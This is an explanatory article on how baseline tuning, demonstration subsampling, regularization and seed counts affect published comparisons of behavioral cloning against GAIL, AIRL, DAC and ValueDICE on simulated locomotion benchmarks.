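# Baseline tuning and statistical reporting in comparisons of imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

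## What is compared when reward learning is set against policy copying?

In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from recorded examples of the task done well. This suits tasks such as driving, where engineers can collect good behavior far more easily than they can write a formula to score it. The two main approaches are behavioral cloning (BC) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). BC trains a model to predict the action the demonstrator took in each situation. IRL infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behavior, then trains an agent to maximize that reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a driver at an intersection, where BC learns to turn right and IRL looks for the features of the expert's driving that account for the turn.

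Since 2016, many papers have reported that agents trained on a learned reward outperform agents trained to copy an expert's actions. It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from the methods rather than from how experimenters tuned them, ran them and combined the scores.

### States, policies and demonstrations

At each time step, an agent observes a *state* s and takes an *action* a. In Hopper, a standard test task with a simulated one-legged robot, the state is a list of 11 numbers and the action is a list of 3. The *dynamics* of the environment determine the next state. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In most of this literature, it is a neural network. Running a policy for a full episode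 produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a trajectory from the demonstrator, whom most papers call the expert.

On the usual benchmarks, the expert is a program. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an expert on the task's true reward and then hid that reward from the learners. This setup is artificial, but it lets the experimenter measure every imitator by its true return.

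### Copying the action

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the BC objective as

maximize over π: the average of log π(a|s) over all demonstrated pairs (s, a).

In policy copying, training raises the probability of the actions the expert took, just as training an image classifier raises the probability of the correct label. The policy does not have to run in the environment while it learns.

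Policy copying is convenient but prone to *compounding error*: one mistake leads to observations unlike anything in the demonstrations, and further mistakes follow. Suppose a cloned driver drifts half a meter toward the verge. The expert never drifted, so the data contain no example of how to steer back, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) gave the standard account of this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions, as in robot control, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

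BC is nonetheless now the main basis of large-scale robot control, according to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026). In the paper's experiments on two simulated manipulation tasks, BC policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, while BC policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better. Because BC includes many methods, a paper that reports beating "behavioral cloning" has shown this only for the version it tested.

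### Inferring a reward

Most IRL algorithms repeat two steps, which Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2023) set out in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*:

1. Construct a reward function from the demonstrations, and optionally from trajectories of the current policy.
2. Train the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in the environment.

The policy runs in the environment during the second step, so it reaches the states its own mistakes lead to, and training can correct those mistakes there. This is the main reason to expect an advantage over BC.

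Inferring the reward is the difficult step because many rewards explain the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Algorithms therefore add conditions to narrow the choice. A common one is maximum entropy, which selects the most random policy that still matches the expert.

Learning a reward first is not an advantage in itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a standard entropy-regularized form of IRL is equivalent to maximum-likelihood BC when the permitted rewards are exactly the scaled log-probabilities of the permitted policies. With any other set of rewards the two can differ, and the set may carry real prior knowledge, for example that the reward is a simple sum of a few known features. Any advantage for IRL has to come from such knowledge or from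 how finite networks train on finite data in practice.

### Adversarial imitation and its missing reward

Running a complete reinforcement learning procedure for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, an algorithm that avoids this and became the standard method to compare with BC. GAIL trains a policy alongside a *discriminator*, a classifier whose output D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. In each round, the current policy runs in the environment to produce trajectories, the discriminator takes a training step on those trajectories and the demonstrations, and the policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with a reward computed from D.

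*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways to turn D into a reward, including the three below. The numbers are the rewards a policy receives for a pair when D is 0.1 (probably the learner's), 0.5 (undecided) or 0.9 (probably the expert's).

| Reward | Where it comes from | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
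| ln D | alternative tested by Orsini and colleagues | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rise with D, but the first is always positive and the second always negative, which matters when episode length can vary. Papers also define D differently. Ho and Ermon use it for the probability that the pair came from the learner, while Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank use it for the probability that the pair came from the expert and list ln D as GAIL's reward. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name GAIL alone which reward an experiment used.

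If the policy matches the expert perfectly, no classifier can do better than guess, so the discriminator's output D tends to 0.5 for every state-action pair. GAIL's reward is then 0.69 everywhere, and a new agent trained on it would have no basis for choosing between actions. A discriminator from a run that stopped earlier does contain a signal, but only about how the expert differs from that run's partly trained policy.

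Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, is an attempt to repair this. They give the discriminator a fixed form,

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π is the current policy. A line of algebra turns ln D − ln(1 − D) into f − ln π(a|s). At the optimum D is still 0.5 everywhere, just as in GAIL, but f is not flat: it equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, and it can be read out and kept.

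This f is still a poor reward for a new environment, because it scores each action by how good it was under the old dynamics. So Fu and colleagues split it further:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount on later rewards. The two h terms absorb what they call shaping, a bonus for moving between states that leaves the best policy unchanged in the training environment but can mislead an agent elsewhere. What remains, g(s), depends on the state alone. They proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

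GAIL and AIRL therefore support different conclusions. Ho and Ermon present GAIL as a way to obtain a policy without the IRL step, and Fu and colleagues do not count it as a method for recovering rewards. Yet many claims that reward learning beats copying rest on GAIL or its descendants. When GAIL outperforms BC, the result is evidence that practice in the environment helps when a classifier supplies the feedback, but not that the expert's objective was recovered.

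### What each method requires

BC requires only demonstrations. GAIL can learn from few demonstrations but needs many environment steps. Ho and Ermon trained it for 25 million steps (500 rounds of 50,000) on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and for 75 million on a simulated humanoid. They note that this is comparable to what the expert needed to learn from the true reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) later cut the requirement by an average factor of 10, which would still leave a few million steps on tasks of this size. A graph that compares the methods at equal numbers of demonstrations therefore doesn't account for the difference in environment steps. That may be reasonable in a simulator, where steps are easy to collect, but it may not be on a physical robot.

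The methods also differ in how many *hyperparameters* they have. These are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, the network size or the weight decay (a penalty on large network weights). BC has a few. Adversarial imitation adds a second network and a whole reinforcement learning algorithm, each with its own hyperparameters, and Orsini and colleagues varied 57 hyperparameters in their first sweep.

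A *tuning budget* is the number of hyperparameter configurations a method may try before its reported run. Even 13 random tries give about a one-half chance of finding a configuration among the best 5%. If one method gets 13 tries and the other uses its default settings, the comparison partly reflects the difference in their budgets. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank gave all their algorithms the same budget for this reason.

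Experimenters then pick the best try using a measure called the *selection rule*. One option is the true return. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each configuration at 10 points during training, averaged the reward over 10 episodes each time, and kept the highest average. This requires runs in the environment and a known reward, neither of which BC is supposed to need. The other common option for BC is prediction error on demonstrations held out of training, which needs neither but can choose badly. Park and Levine found that their cloned policies generally performed as well or better as held-out error grew, and that the policy with the lowest held-out error was substantially worse than the final one. Choosing a baseline by held-out error can therefore make BC look weaker than it is.

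Chance also affects the results. A *seed* is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run, including the network's initial weights and the order of the data, so "five seeds" means five independent runs. Fu and colleagues average their results over five runs, and Park and Levine average most of theirs over two.

### Putting scores on one scale

Returns on different tasks are not comparable: an expert scores about 3,571 on Hopper and about −4 on Reacher, a simulated arm. Most papers therefore rescale them. The *normalized score* is

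(return − random return) / (expert return − random return),

so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1. *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of datasets, multiplies the result by 100. On Hopper, Ho and Ermon report a return of 14.47 for a random policy, 3,571.38 for the expert and 1,025.84 for BC trained on 11 trajectories. The normalized score of BC is then (1,025.84 − 14.47) / (3,571.38 − 14.47), or about 0.28. GAIL, with a return of 3,615.00 from the same number of trajectories, scores 1.01. Papers then combine such scores over tasks with a plain mean or, more recently, with the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half.

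### Two forms of the claim

The claim that reward learning beats copying comes in two forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Some comparisons test whether reward learning performs better than policy copying in the environment where the demonstrations were made. Ho and Ermon reported that GAIL did much better than BC on most of their physics-based tasks, though BC did better on Reacher when demonstrations were scarce. Fu and colleagues found that the unrestricted version of AIRL performed about as well as GAIL, but they did not include BC. The state-only version, which is designed to transfer, scored 892 on HalfCheetah against 1,840 for the unrestricted version, so a more transferable reward can reduce performance in the original environment.

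**Better performance under changed dynamics.** Here the transitions differ between demonstration and test. A reward can in principle be used to train a new policy for the changed environment, whereas a cloned policy can only repeat actions that suited the old one. Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" by disabling and shrinking two of its legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a policy that GAIL had trained on the intact body and 315.5 for training on the true reward. The table again has no BC result. The comparison is also uneven for a reason unrelated to tuning, because the AIRL agent was trained afresh in the altered body and the GAIL policy was not retrained.

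A newer experiment does include BC, and its results complicate the simple version of the claim. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that demonstrations in a single environment only partly identify the reward. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations and measured its worst shortfall in return over 1,000 unseen environments, with 20 seeds. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, BC had the smallest shortfall, at 0.15, compared with 0.18 for IRL and 0.27 for a policy retrained on GAIL's reward. When IRL used demonstrations from ten environments with varied dynamics, its shortfall fell to about 0.03. But a method that learns one robust policy from varied environments, with no reward to re-optimize, reached 0.05, so most of the improvement on this test came with the variety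 of the data. On a second, less evenly varied set of environments, that method's shortfall rose to 0.24, while the best reward learner reached 0.13, so the learned reward made a clear difference there. The problems had only 20 states and 5 actions, small enough to solve without neural-network approximation.

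## How were the first behavioral cloning baselines set up?

When Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in 2016, they also set the pattern for testing BC against it. Two later papers adopted parts of their procedure. One introduced Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), a faster descendant of GAIL that reuses stored steps from earlier in training. The other, *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019), introduced ValueDICE, which trains a policy to match the expert's overall distribution of states and actions. ValueDICE has no explicit reward or separate reinforcement learning step, and it can run on demonstrations alone.

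In all three papers, the new method beat BC on most tasks when there were few demonstrations. How much we can conclude about BC from these results depends on its training data, its stopping rule and the number of runs used to compute each score.

### Subsampling: how 4,000 pairs become 200

Ho and Ermon did not train on whole trajectories. They first discarded most of each one, a step known as *subsampling*. In the DAC paper, Kostrikov and colleagues copied the procedure and described it. For an episode of 1,000 steps, it works as follows:

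1. Run the expert for the whole episode and record all 1,000 state-action pairs.
2. Pick a random starting point among the first 20 steps, say step 7.
3. Keep the pair at that step and every 20th pair after it: steps 7, 27, 47 and so on, up to 987.
4. Throw away the other 950 pairs.

That leaves 50 pairs per trajectory, which matches Ho and Ermon's "about 50". Four trajectories yield 200 pairs instead of 4,000, and 25 yield 1,250 instead of 25,000. The graphs' axes show the number of trajectories, so a reader who sees "4" can easily overestimate the data by a factor of 20.

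Subsampling removes the same 19 of every 20 state-action pairs for BC and GAIL, but it hurts BC more because BC learns only from labeled examples. Between steps 7 and 27, the robot passes through 19 states for which BC has no recorded action. BC has to generalize to these states from the neighboring examples, and its errors can compound.

GAIL does not need a label for each of those states, because its policy visits them during training and learns from the discriminator's rewards there. On the larger tasks, Ho and Ermon's policies collected 50,000 new state-action pairs in every round of training, 250 times the 200 pairs in four subsampled expert trajectories. GAIL uses those 200 pairs only as the discriminator's examples of good behavior, while BC has no other training data.

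Subsampling also differs from having fewer demonstrations. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank point out that thinned trajectories tend to cover the state space better than a smaller number of complete ones. For example, 200 pairs spread over four episodes include four different starts and every stage of the task, while the first 200 steps of one episode include only one start and no ending. They conclude that results with and without subsampling are not directly comparable, and that readers can easily miss the difference because Ho and Ermon describe subsampling in an appendix.

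### How Ho and Ermon trained BC

The BC policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 tanh units each, the same architecture Ho and Ermon used for every method and task. They split the demonstrated pairs into 70% for training and 30% for validation, and trained the policy with the Adam optimizer on batches of 128 pairs until the validation error stopped falling.

With four subsampled trajectories, the split left BC about 140 pairs for training and held back 60, so a single batch contained nearly all the training data. On cartpole, a simple balancing task, the smallest dataset was one trajectory, which left about 35 pairs for training. Ho and Ermon mention no such split for GAIL, so its discriminator could presumably use every pair.

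According to *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code* (2017), a blogger's guide to the paper's code, the evaluation script also used the validation set to select the BC policy, keeping the one that did best on it. For the other methods, it kept the policy from the last round of training. BC therefore had a choice of checkpoints that GAIL didn't have, but this choice was based on prediction error. Selecting by prediction error led Park and Levine to a substantially worse policy in their own experiments. Ho and Ermon do not report how their BC policies would have scored with longer training, so the effect of the selection rule on their results is unknown.

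The preprint and its appendix do not report BC's learning rate, the exact form of its loss, or any weight decay or other regularization. In 2016, a peer reviewer of Ho and Ermon complained that for BC "only a batch size is given" and that the dataset was not described in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results. The code that Ho and Ermon released includes the experiment specifications and the expert policies, so a determined reader can recover some details that are not in the paper.

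Ho and Ermon also report no hyperparameter search for BC, but they do report a small one for GAIL on Reacher, where it was losing to BC. With four trajectories, BC scored −10.97 and GAIL −67.23, while the expert scored −4.09. Ho and Ermon then tried two strengths of an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The better one raised GAIL's score to −32.37, still well behind BC. With 18 trajectories, the bonus raised GAIL's score from −8.25 to −5.04, close to BC's −4.76. The bonus did not change which method scored higher, but they describe no matching attempt to improve BC on the tasks where it was behind.

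### What the original scores show

The preprint lists returns for each dataset size. The table below converts them to normalized scores for the four locomotion tasks that use the same sizes, with BC first and GAIL second.

| Task | 4 trajectories (about 200 pairs) | 11 (550) | 18 (900) | 25 (1,250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.04 / 1.01 | 0.19 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 1.06 | 0.84 / 1.08 |
| Hopper | 0.01 / 1.01 | 0.28 / 1.01 | 0.54 / 1.01 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
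| Walker | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 1.02 | 0.19 / 1.04 | 0.24 / 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.39 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.98 |

With four trajectories, BC does no better than a random policy on three of the four tasks. With more trajectories, it improves steadily on HalfCheetah and Hopper and nearly catches up. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that BC reached satisfactory performance "with enough data" on all four tasks, but in their experiment that meant at most 1,250 pairs, the equivalent of one and a quarter full episodes of 1,000 steps. The GAIL paper is therefore good evidence that BC struggles with a few hundred scattered pairs, but it has no results for BC on 25 complete trajectories.

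In the Walker row, BC scores 0.89 with 11 trajectories and 0.19 with 18. Chance in training is a likelier cause of this drop than the extra expert data. In the preprint, Ho and Ermon computed each mean and standard deviation over 50 test episodes. They also averaged over seven separately trained policies, but only for cartpole, acrobot, mountain car and Reacher. This implies that each score in the table above comes from a single trained policy. The ± figures beside the returns measure how much that policy's return varied between episodes, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. On Ant, where BC and GAIL are only 0.06 apart at 11 trajectories, one policy per method is not enough to tell which method is better.

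Another peer reviewer raised this problem, writing that the paper seemed to have neglected the effect of random initialization and asking for error bars. In the published version, Ho and Ermon state that they ran all algorithms five to seven times in every environment except Humanoid, where they lacked the time. They found that GAIL's results varied very little between seeds on the larger tasks and that the baselines generally fell short of the expert even with the largest datasets, so the main finding held after the extra runs. The blogger who reran the released code also got results comparable to the paper's on cartpole and mountain car, except that GAIL did noticeably worse on cartpole with 7 and 10 trajectories, where the preprint lists a perfect score with no variation.

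The Humanoid results are the strongest evidence that a lack of data doesn't fully explain BC's poor results. Ho and Ermon used up to 240 trajectories, or about 12,000 state-action pairs, and BC reached a normalized score of 0.59 while GAIL reached 1.08. But each Humanoid state has 376 numbers, compared with 11 in Hopper, so 12,000 pairs may still be too few. Humanoid is also the only task without repeated runs.

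### What DAC and ValueDICE took over

Kostrikov and colleagues replicated Ho and Ermon's setup for DAC, including the subsampling. Their main comparison uses four demonstrations, or 200 state-action pairs. They ran 10 seeds, an improvement on the original, and averaged 10 test episodes per seed. They describe DAC's own networks in detail, including the learning rate decay schedule, but give no network, loss, stopping rule or regularization for BC.

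One of their side experiments shows how low this baseline was. On Hopper, they replaced GAIL's discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. An episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls, so a constant reward encourages the agent to stay upright. The agent reached a return of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed BC without seeing any demonstrations.

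For ValueDICE, Kostrikov and colleagues used the demonstrations from Ho and Ermon's paper and produced the BC scores in their one-trajectory comparison with the original GAIL code. It is unclear which network BC used, because their appendix gives two hidden layers of 256 units for all algorithms, while Ho and Ermon's published setup has layers of 100. If the GAIL code ran with its original settings, ValueDICE had a larger and more modern network than the BC baseline.

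The table sets out what each paper reports about BC. The GAIL column follows the preprint, except where it mentions the published version.

| Setting for BC | GAIL (2016) | DAC (2018) | ValueDICE (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 hidden layers of 100 tanh units | not reported | 2 hidden layers of 256 units in the appendix, but some BC scores come from the GAIL code |
| Loss | supervised learning, exact form not reported | not reported | negative log-likelihood in the background section, not confirmed for the baseline |
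| Stopping rule | when error on the held-out 30% stops falling | not reported | not reported |
| Regularization | not reported | not reported | not reported for the main comparisons; orthogonal regularization in one extra test |
| Action at test | not reported | no random noise | mean action |
| Trajectories | 4 to 25 on most locomotion tasks; 1 to 10 on classic control; 4 to 18 on Reacher; 80 to 240 on Humanoid | 4 in the main comparison | 1 and 10 |
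| Subsampling | about 50 pairs per trajectory | every 20th pair | not reported |
| Seeds | 7 on four small tasks; in the published version, 5 to 7 on all but Humanoid | 10 | 10 |
| Test episodes per policy | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Hyperparameter search | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The setting in the test actions row can affect BC in particular. A policy for continuous actions usually outputs a mean and a spread. At test time, the experimenter can sample an action from that distribution or take the mean. Sampling pushes the agent slightly off course at every step, and a GAIL policy, unlike a BC policy, has acted under such noise during training. Kostrikov and colleagues removed the noise in both of their papers, which favors BC. Ho and Ermon do not state which option they used.

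The new methods received some tuning, even though the row on hyperparameter search is empty. The DAC paper mentions an alternative way to compute rewards at the end of an episode, which was much less stable. The ValueDICE paper mentions early experiments with another way of writing its measure of distance between policy and expert, which performed poorly. Such trial and error is a normal part of developing an algorithm, but it is also tuning, and neither paper describes a comparable effort for BC.

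The three papers are also not fully independent. They share a procedure, a set of demonstrations or a code base, and ValueDICE's BC scores come at least partly from the program that produced GAIL's. If that program trained BC badly, the BC scores in both papers are affected. The finding in all three papers that BC does poorly on little data is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from three separate attempts to make BC work.

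### Should researchers subsample at all?

Kostrikov and colleagues write in the DAC paper that they subsampled trajectories, as Ho and Ermon had, to make the imitation task harder. They add that BC is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories. So the people who ran these comparisons knew that the size of the gap between BC and GAIL depended on subsampling.

The ValueDICE results suggest the same thing. With 10 trajectories, Kostrikov and colleagues found that ValueDICE still did best, but BC could also recover the expert's performance. Ho and Ermon gave BC 11 trajectories on the same family of tasks and got normalized scores between 0.19 and 0.89. Subsampling would explain most of the difference if the ValueDICE experiments kept every pair, because BC would then have had up to 10,000 pairs to learn from, compared with about 550 in the GAIL experiments. The ValueDICE paper never mentions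 subsampling, so it is unclear whether they did.

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) later rejected this practice in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* because they saw little practical justification for it. They describe it as a way to make the task harder for BC in particular. They trained on 11 complete trajectories for each locomotion task, and BC came close to the expert on almost every task when they chose its hyperparameters by true return.

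Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank recommend against subsampling on economic grounds. Collecting trajectories is the expensive part of imitation learning, because someone has to drive the car or steer the robot arm through the whole task. Once that is done, 1,000 recorded pairs cost about the same as 50. An engineer with four demonstrations would have no reason to delete 95% of the data, so a test that uses only the remaining 5% measures performance in a situation that rarely arises. They also note that BC performs better without subsampling.

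A benchmark can't rank methods that all match the expert, and the standard locomotion tasks are easy enough for this to happen with a modest number of full trajectories. Using fewer complete trajectories, instead of subsampling each one, makes the test harder and matches a shortage that practitioners face. Some real records are sparse to begin with, though, such as logs that store a vehicle's position only once a minute.

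The one-trajectory comparison in the ValueDICE paper comes closest to such a test, and BC usually failed to recover the expert there. If that trajectory was complete, BC had up to 1,000 pairs, five times as many as in the main DAC comparison, so subsampling cannot fully explain its weakness. Kostrikov and colleagues also ran a version in which neither method could interact with the environment. There, they gave BC the same orthogonal regularization as ValueDICE's policy, a penalty that keeps the weight vectors within each layer close to perpendicular. ValueDICE still performed better, and other researchers later re-examined this result.

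## Can a regularized behavioral cloning baseline close the gap?

In Kostrikov and colleagues' offline test of ValueDICE, BC and ValueDICE learned from the same single trajectory without access to the environment, so a difference in data cannot easily explain why BC did worse. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause.

Li and colleagues had a theoretical reason to doubt that ValueDICE was the better algorithm. Earlier proofs had shown that no algorithm that learns only from demonstrations can do much better than BC in the worst case. Another method could still do better on particular tasks, but Li and colleagues consider the standard locomotion tasks similar to the hardest problems in those proofs, where one wrong action ends all further reward.

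### Overfitting and weight decay

Li and colleagues first reproduced the offline result on locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in most of these benchmarks. They trained each method on one complete expert trajectory with five seeds, and BC again finished behind ValueDICE. The learning curves showed that this was because BC performed well early in training and then got worse.

This is *overfitting*. The network first learns the broad relation between states and actions, which also holds in states it has not seen. With more training, it fits the details of its few examples, and its predictions for states between those examples get worse.

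Weight decay is a standard remedy. With it, training minimizes

sum of (predicted action − expert action)² + λ × (sum of squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network needs large weights to change its output sharply between neighboring states, so the penalty favors smoother policies. Li and colleagues found that even a small weight decay brought BC level with ValueDICE and close to the expert.

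ValueDICE's code includes orthogonal regularization of the policy network, with a coefficient of 0.0001. Li and colleagues also tested ValueDICE without this regularization, and it performed poorly. Both methods therefore depended on regularization when learning from only one trajectory.

Missing regularization cannot fully explain the original gap, however, because BC had the same regularization as ValueDICE's policy in the original test. Li and colleagues also changed what the BC network outputs. In the original code, it outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over actions, using shared hidden layers for both. They replaced this with a network that outputs a single action, and trained it on squared error. They report that the Gaussian version performed very poorly.

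This may be because the Gaussian loss divides the squared error by 2σ², where σ is the predicted standard deviation. The same error counts 100 times as much at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1. As the fit improves and σ shrinks, small errors on a few examples can dominate the training of the shared layers.

Kostrikov and colleagues had a sensible reason to give BC a Gaussian policy, since ValueDICE uses one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this was an attempt at fairness. But a shared design can suit one method better than the other, so identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison.

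In Li and colleagues' experiments, BC with a single-action output still lost to ValueDICE until they added weight decay. They do not report a run with weight decay on the Gaussian version, so it is unclear how much of the original gap came from the Gaussian output and how much from the lack of weight decay. They also do not report how they chose the weight decay strength. If they chose it by true return, their BC used information that a practitioner with only demonstrations would not have.

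Early stopping, another remedy they mention, has a similar problem, because held-out error can be a poor guide to when to stop. Ho and Ermon had already used early stopping for BC, so overfitting is a less likely explanation for BC's weak scores in the GAIL paper. Li and colleagues attribute those scores to subsampling.

### Why offline ValueDICE reduces to copying

Li and colleagues also argue that ValueDICE, without access to the environment, is close to being BC in another form. Their argument starts from its training objective. ValueDICE trains a policy π against a second network, ν, which gives every state-action pair a score. The objective is simplest when the discount is zero, so that later steps do not count. Up to a constant, it is then

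log(average of exp ν(s, a) over the recorded pairs) − (average of the ν scores of the actions π would choose in the recorded states).

The policy tries to make this quantity large, and ν tries to make it small.

Suppose that in one recorded state the expert brakes, while the policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1. The score for accelerating does not appear in the first term, because the expert never accelerated in that state. If ν raises that score by 100, the policy's expected score in this state rises by 10, and the objective falls because the first term does not change to offset it. Since ν can raise the score without limit, the policy can prevent an unlimited fall only by braking with probability 1, as a cloned policy would.

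Li and colleagues proved that with finitely many states and a zero discount, the BC solution is an optimal solution to ValueDICE's objective, though not the only one, because the objective doesn't constrain the policy in states the expert never visited.

The zero-discount version also outperformed unregularized BC in the experiments. Its objective ignores where an action leads, so the ability to plan a return to the expert's path cannot explain its better performance.

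Li and colleagues have no proof for ValueDICE's usual discount of 0.99. They did prove that BC's policy is the only optimal solution for a related method, which minimizes the total absolute difference between how often the policy and the demonstrations visit each state-action pair. They assume a finite number of states, episodes of fixed length, a deterministic expert, a single demonstrated trajectory, and a policy that acts uniformly at random in any state outside that trajectory.

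The proof works backward from the final step. At any step, the difference equals 2(1 − pq), where p is the probability that the policy reaches the expert's state and q is the probability that it then takes the expert's action. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the difference is 2 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.56. At the final step, the policy can reduce the difference only by raising q to 1. At earlier steps, choosing the expert's action reduces the difference at that step and gives the policy its best chance of staying on the expert's path.

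This theorem does not apply to ValueDICE itself, because ValueDICE measures the difference between policy and expert by the KL divergence, which can be undefined when the two cover different state-action pairs. Li and colleagues conjecture that their conclusion also holds for other adversarial methods. Neither proof covers how a neural network will generalize to new states, so the evidence for the benchmark tasks comes from experiments. In one experiment, ValueDICE's learning curves looked much the same with and without access to the environment, as one would expect if it was mainly copying the expert.

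If Li and colleagues are right, ValueDICE's offline win is weak evidence that matching the expert's long-run behavior helps. The experiment came closer to comparing two ways of fitting the expert's actions, one with better settings.

### Deterministic transitions and the length of the episode

BC can do well with only one demonstration, despite the usual account of compounding error. Li and colleagues explain that this account assumes the policy has some chance of a mistake at every step. That assumption can fail when transitions are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

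A cloned policy that stores a deterministic expert's action for every recorded state can only go wrong if it starts an episode in a new state. From a recorded starting state, it takes the expert's first action and arrives in the expert's second state, where it also has a recorded action, and so on to the end of the episode.

With random transitions, the clone can land in an unrecorded state at any step, even after copying the expert perfectly up to that point. There are H steps at which this can happen, and each time the clone can lose up to H in later reward. That is the source of the square in the general bound. For |S| states, m complete demonstrations of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues cite these limits on the gap between BC and the expert:

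- |S|H/m with deterministic transitions
- |S|H²/m in general

With 20 states, 1,000 steps and 200 demonstrations, and leaving out the constants and logarithms in the full results, the deterministic bound is 20 × 1,000 / 200 = 100, or 10% of the largest possible return. The general bound is 20 × 1,000² / 200 = 100,000, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1,000. Reducing the general bound to 100 would take 200,000 demonstrations.

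The MuJoCo locomotion tasks favor BC because their transitions are almost deterministic and their episodes start from a narrow range of positions. The theorem still applies only loosely, because a simulated robot has continuous states and almost never returns to exactly the same one. The cloned policy has to generalize from nearby states even when it starts close to a recorded position, and regularization can help with that. Subsampling the demonstrations also invalidates the argument, because it leaves gaps in the recorded path.

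Li and colleagues conclude that the locomotion tasks are easier than researchers had assumed and call for benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting states.

### When does the policy class contain the expert?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar conclusion about the benchmarks a year earlier in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, from a different starting point. They asked whether the network being trained can represent the expert's policy. When it can, the problem is called *realizable*. They then divided imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations for simplicity.

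In the table below, T is the number of steps and ε is the rate at which BC disagrees with the expert on the expert's own states. u is the largest cost of a single wrong action. C is an upper bound, across all states, on the ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. The example uses T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 10.

| Regime | Assumptions | Limit on BC's extra cost | Example |
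|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The network can represent the expert | 0 | 0 |
| "Goldilocks" | It cannot, but the expert sometimes visits every state the learner reaches | the smaller of TCuε and T²ε | 10 |
| Hard | It cannot, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits | T²ε | 1,000 |

In the Goldilocks regime, a learner with a simulator can do better than BC without more help from the expert. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in the simulator, estimating which expert states it visits more often than the expert did, and giving those states more weight in training. With accurate estimates, this reduces the limit to Tuε, or 1 in the example. GAIL has the same kind of access to the environment, so this is the regime where practice could give it a real advantage. Spencer and colleagues argue that in the hard regime, the learner needs to keep consulting the expert.

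They place the usual benchmarks in the easy regime and tested this by training BC on 25 expert trajectories with seven seeds. On Walker, BC reached a return of 5,349, compared with the expert's 5,496. It reached 92% of the expert's return on Hopper and slightly more than 100% on HalfCheetah, although a second set of results in the appendix gives 97% for HalfCheetah. Ant was the weakest of the locomotion tasks, at 80%, with large variation for both BC and the expert.

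Ho and Ermon's BC had also used 25 trajectories on Walker, but its normalized score was only 0.24. Spencer and colleagues trained a larger network, with two hidden layers of 512 units instead of 100, for 20 million optimization steps. They say that stronger optimization and different model classes gave reasonable results where earlier authors had reported weak ones. But they also trained new experts and do not mention subsampling, so the difference in scores has several possible causes. They did not run GAIL or another adversarial method alongside BC.

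Their results also fit Li and colleagues' finding on overfitting. Twenty million steps of training did little visible harm with 25 trajectories, while Li and colleagues saw performance fall during training on just one trajectory. Weight decay probably matters most when demonstrations are very scarce.

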